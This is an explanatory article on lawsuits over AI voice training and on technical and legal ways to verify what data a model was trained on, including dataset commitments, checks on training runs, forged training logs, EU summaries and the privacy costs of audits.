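In late July, Google and Meta asked the court to dismiss the cases. According to *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an article from the compliance company Kaamel, Google argues that finding recordings on the internet doesn't show that it used them, and that natural-sounding speech doesn't show that it made voiceprints of the plaintiffs. Google adds that the complaint doesn't allege that anyone would recognise its AI voices as the plaintiffs' own. Meta likewise argues that the plaintiffs are speculating about which recordings it used. Apple's lawyers made the same point, saying that the plaintiffs "allege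 only that their recordings are available on the internet", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

A company can argue that a complaint lacks facts without denying that it used the recordings. Meta has separately called the plaintiffs' claim incorrect. Google told the judge that it trains on licensed YouTube content, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (2026). That content could include the plaintiffs' voices, since YouTube hosts archived broadcasts by one plaintiff, Carol Marin, and a career interview with another, Rogers.

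Scraping logs, licensing records and lists of dataset versions could settle whether a company used the plaintiffs' recordings. The plaintiffs would normally get these records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. But a judge may dismiss the case before discovery because the plaintiffs don't yet have the facts in those records.

A membership test might supply some of those facts. Meta withheld the weights of Voicebox, one of the models in the complaint, but released parts of two others, MMS and SeamlessM4T. Tests on large pretraining sets have done little better than guessing, so a clear result is unlikely. But the plaintiffs need only a reasonable inference at this stage, and a judge might give some weight to a result that would fall well short of proof at trial.

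#### Whether training on a voice makes a voiceprint

Even a complete list of recordings might not decide the Illinois cases. The plaintiffs say the models' weights contain their voiceprints. That would be hard to show for a large model, which may learn little from one speaker beyond a slight improvement in its general ability. How developers prepared the data could provide more direct evidence. Alania-2's developers sorted their clips by speaker, and a developer who did this with embeddings would have computed something much like a voiceprint.

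Two earlier cases suggest what courts will look for. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer objected to a drive-through voice assistant. The judge wrote in 2022 that pitch, accent or speed alone can't identify a person, but let the case continue because the system allegedly combined such measurements to recognise repeat customers. *Delgado v. Meta* concerns speech that a user sent through Facebook and Messenger. In May 2026 the court refused to rule for Meta without a trial. It held that the plaintiff had to show only that Meta processed her voice in a way that could identify her, even if Meta never identified her.

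Delgado had used Meta's products directly, so she didn't have to establish how the company got her speech, but the Illinois plaintiffs do. In October 2026, Yelovets wrote in *When a voice becomes data* that their allegations were still unproven and that the cases would draw attention to the records needed to test them.

### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had much better evidence about where two synthetic voices came from. According to their complaint, strangers hired them in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. One buyer told Lehrman that his recordings were only for academic research, and another told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors later found that Lovo, which sells synthetic speech, was offering voices like theirs under the names "Kyle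 Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They say the buyers worked for Lovo.

The orders, messages and payments connect particular recordings with Lovo, the company that sold the voices. They leave few other plausible reasons for the resemblance, though they don't prove that Lovo trained on the recordings. Rogers has far more published audio than either actor, but no comparable link to Meta.

In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan let several claims proceed, including breach of contract and commercial use of the actors' voices under New York law. He dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, including the one about training as the actors had first presented it. The ruling decided only which claims could go forward. Like Greene, the actors could still win on the use of their voices without proving how the company built its model.

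### Committing to a dataset before training

Besides money, the Illinois plaintiffs in the Meta case, represented by Loevy & Loevy, want the court to make the company name its sources and either destroy its models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' data. If a court ordered retraining, someone would have to check that the new model was trained without the plaintiffs' recordings.

A developer could make this easier by committing to its dataset before training. It would hash every recording, then hash the results together in pairs until a single number remained. It could publish this number without revealing anything useful about the recordings, and the number would no longer match if any recording were later changed. With 2.2 billion clips, the developer could prove that one clip was in the original dataset by supplying 32 other hashes, about a kilobyte of data.

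The published number doesn't show that the list is complete, so a company could leave audiobooks off it and train on them anyway. A narrator also can't reliably find her own file by its hash, because the developer may have converted the file to another format or cut out the silences. Someone still has to examine the recordings and then check that the listed data produced the model.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways to do the second check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call any method that convinces a verifier which data a model was trained on a "proof of training data". The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next.

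Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the researchers also use the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the log lists data that the developer never used, this temporary improvement should be missing for that data. In their experiments with language models, the checks caught every attack known from earlier research on verifying training runs.

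Spot checks are much less likely to catch a small omission than a large one. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer used unlisted recordings in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen stretches has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the unlisted recordings appear in only one stretch, the chance is 5%. A check that would expose a large hidden dataset could therefore miss one narrator's audiobooks.

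### Forged training logs

Zhifeng Kong, Amrita Roy Chowdhury and Kamalika Chaudhuri showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) that a developer might construct a false training log to deny using data it had used. Models learn from small batches of data, and each batch changes the weights slightly. To remove a recording from the log, the developer finds a batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and lists that batch instead.

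Suppose the real batch changed two weights by 0.300 and −0.120, and a batch without the narrator's recording would have changed them by 0.301 and −0.119. If the verifier allows differences of up to 0.002, both batches pass, so the developer can log the second in place of the first. The developer can repeat this for every batch that contained the recording and produce a log that omits it.

The verifier has to allow some difference, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different processors. The forgery also depends on the developer having enough other data and being free to choose from it after training. Kong and colleagues tested the forgery on small image classifiers, not on voice generators.

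In *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024), Mohamed Suliman and colleagues found that existing forgeries differ from the real training steps by much more than ordinary differences between processors can explain, so a strict verifier who knew the developer's hardware could detect them. Better forgeries may still be possible, so a company shouldn't be able to refute a strong membership result just by producing a log that omits the recordings.

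Forgery is much harder if the developer publishes a hash of the dataset and fixes the order of the batches before training, because it can't search for substitute batches afterwards. Choi and colleagues include a way for the developer to commit to the random seed, the number that determines this order. To hide a recording, the developer would then need the batch listed for that training step to happen to imitate the real one.

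### Letting a third party inspect the data

An independent inspector could examine a dataset without making it public. She could check that it matches the developer's earlier hash, search it for a person's recordings and report only the result. This would help protect trade secrets, but the inspector would depend on the developer's equipment and cooperation.

In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's engineers erased the newspaper's search results on one of the machines OpenAI had provided for searching its training data. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours on the searches. OpenAI recovered much of the erased material, but without the original folder structure and file names, which the lawyers needed to trace where OpenAI had used the newspaper's articles. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper's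 side had requested and said there was no reason to think any files were lost. An inspector should therefore keep her own copy of the search results, with hashes that can reveal later changes.

### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use the European Commission's template to report the types of data, their approximate amounts and their main sources. They must name large public datasets. For data collected from the web, they list the domains that supplied the most data, normally the top 10% by volume. They can describe licensed collections in general terms.

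A narrator is therefore unlikely to find herself in a training-data summary. If the summary lists LibriSpeech, she can download it and look for her readings. She would learn almost nothing from a YouTube listing about whether her videos were used, and her website is probably too small to be listed. A company that licensed audiobooks from her publisher might not have to name the publisher, let alone the narrators.

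Many voice generators may not need a summary. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only do a narrow task, and give speech transcription as an example. A system that only reads text aloud could fall outside the rule for the same reason, even if it was trained on millions of hours of speech.

The summary could still help someone decide where to look. If it listed a podcast archive, a podcaster would have a better reason to demand records than the fact that her episodes are online.

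### Other things outsiders want to know

Auditors of language models face similar problems when they ask whether a developer trained on benchmark questions. Some benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, uses that order to test for such training. The published order should be no more predictable than a random one to a model that never trained on the file. An auditor can therefore run the rank test on the published order and many shuffled versions, provided the original order really was arbitrary. The test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide.

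Companies also want to know whether a competitor trained on their model's outputs. A radioactive watermark can provide good evidence of this, but it can't show how the competitor got the text. Users may have posted the outputs on public websites, where an ordinary web crawl would collect them.

Claims that a developer excluded dangerous data are the hardest to check, because an auditor has to confirm that something is absent. A developer might say that it removed detailed material on biological weapons before training. If the model can't answer questions on the subject, the filter may have worked, or the model may have learned the material and then learned to refuse.

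Access to the weights would help somewhat. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered such material from the training data of several language models and found that the models resisted substantial further training on it. If a supposedly filtered model recovered the knowledge after very little training, an auditor would have reason to doubt the filter. A slow recovery wouldn't prove that the dataset was clean. Even a filter that catches 99% of 100,000 dangerous documents leaves 1,000, so the auditor would have to inspect the remaining data as well as the developer's description of the filter.

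### The privacy cost of an audit

An auditor who searches a dataset for one person's voice needs a voiceprint of that person and may also have to compute voiceprints for everyone else in the dataset, most of whom haven't agreed to it. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns, based on *Delgado*, that processing voices in a way that could identify people creates a legal risk even if a company never uses the data to identify anyone. A developer that built an index to let narrators find their own voices might therefore face the kind of claim the Illinois plaintiffs are making.

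Searching names and transcripts first would leave the auditor fewer voices to analyse. She could then delete the voiceprints that don't match, as YouTube says it does with the faces of people who haven't enrolled. A company that accepts search requests should also check that each person is asking about their own voice, because otherwise a stalker or an employer could submit someone else's recordings. A spoken check like Alania-2's would help.

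Such a check can't control tests that need only a model's outputs. Cai and colleagues' speaker-level test works with a few recordings of a person, which anyone could take from a public video. If a hospital fine-tuned a voice model on recordings of patients with a speech disorder and released it, a positive result could reveal that someone was a patient. Differentially private training would make this harder to find out, but it would also make it harder for a narrator to find out that a company had trained on her audiobooks without permission.
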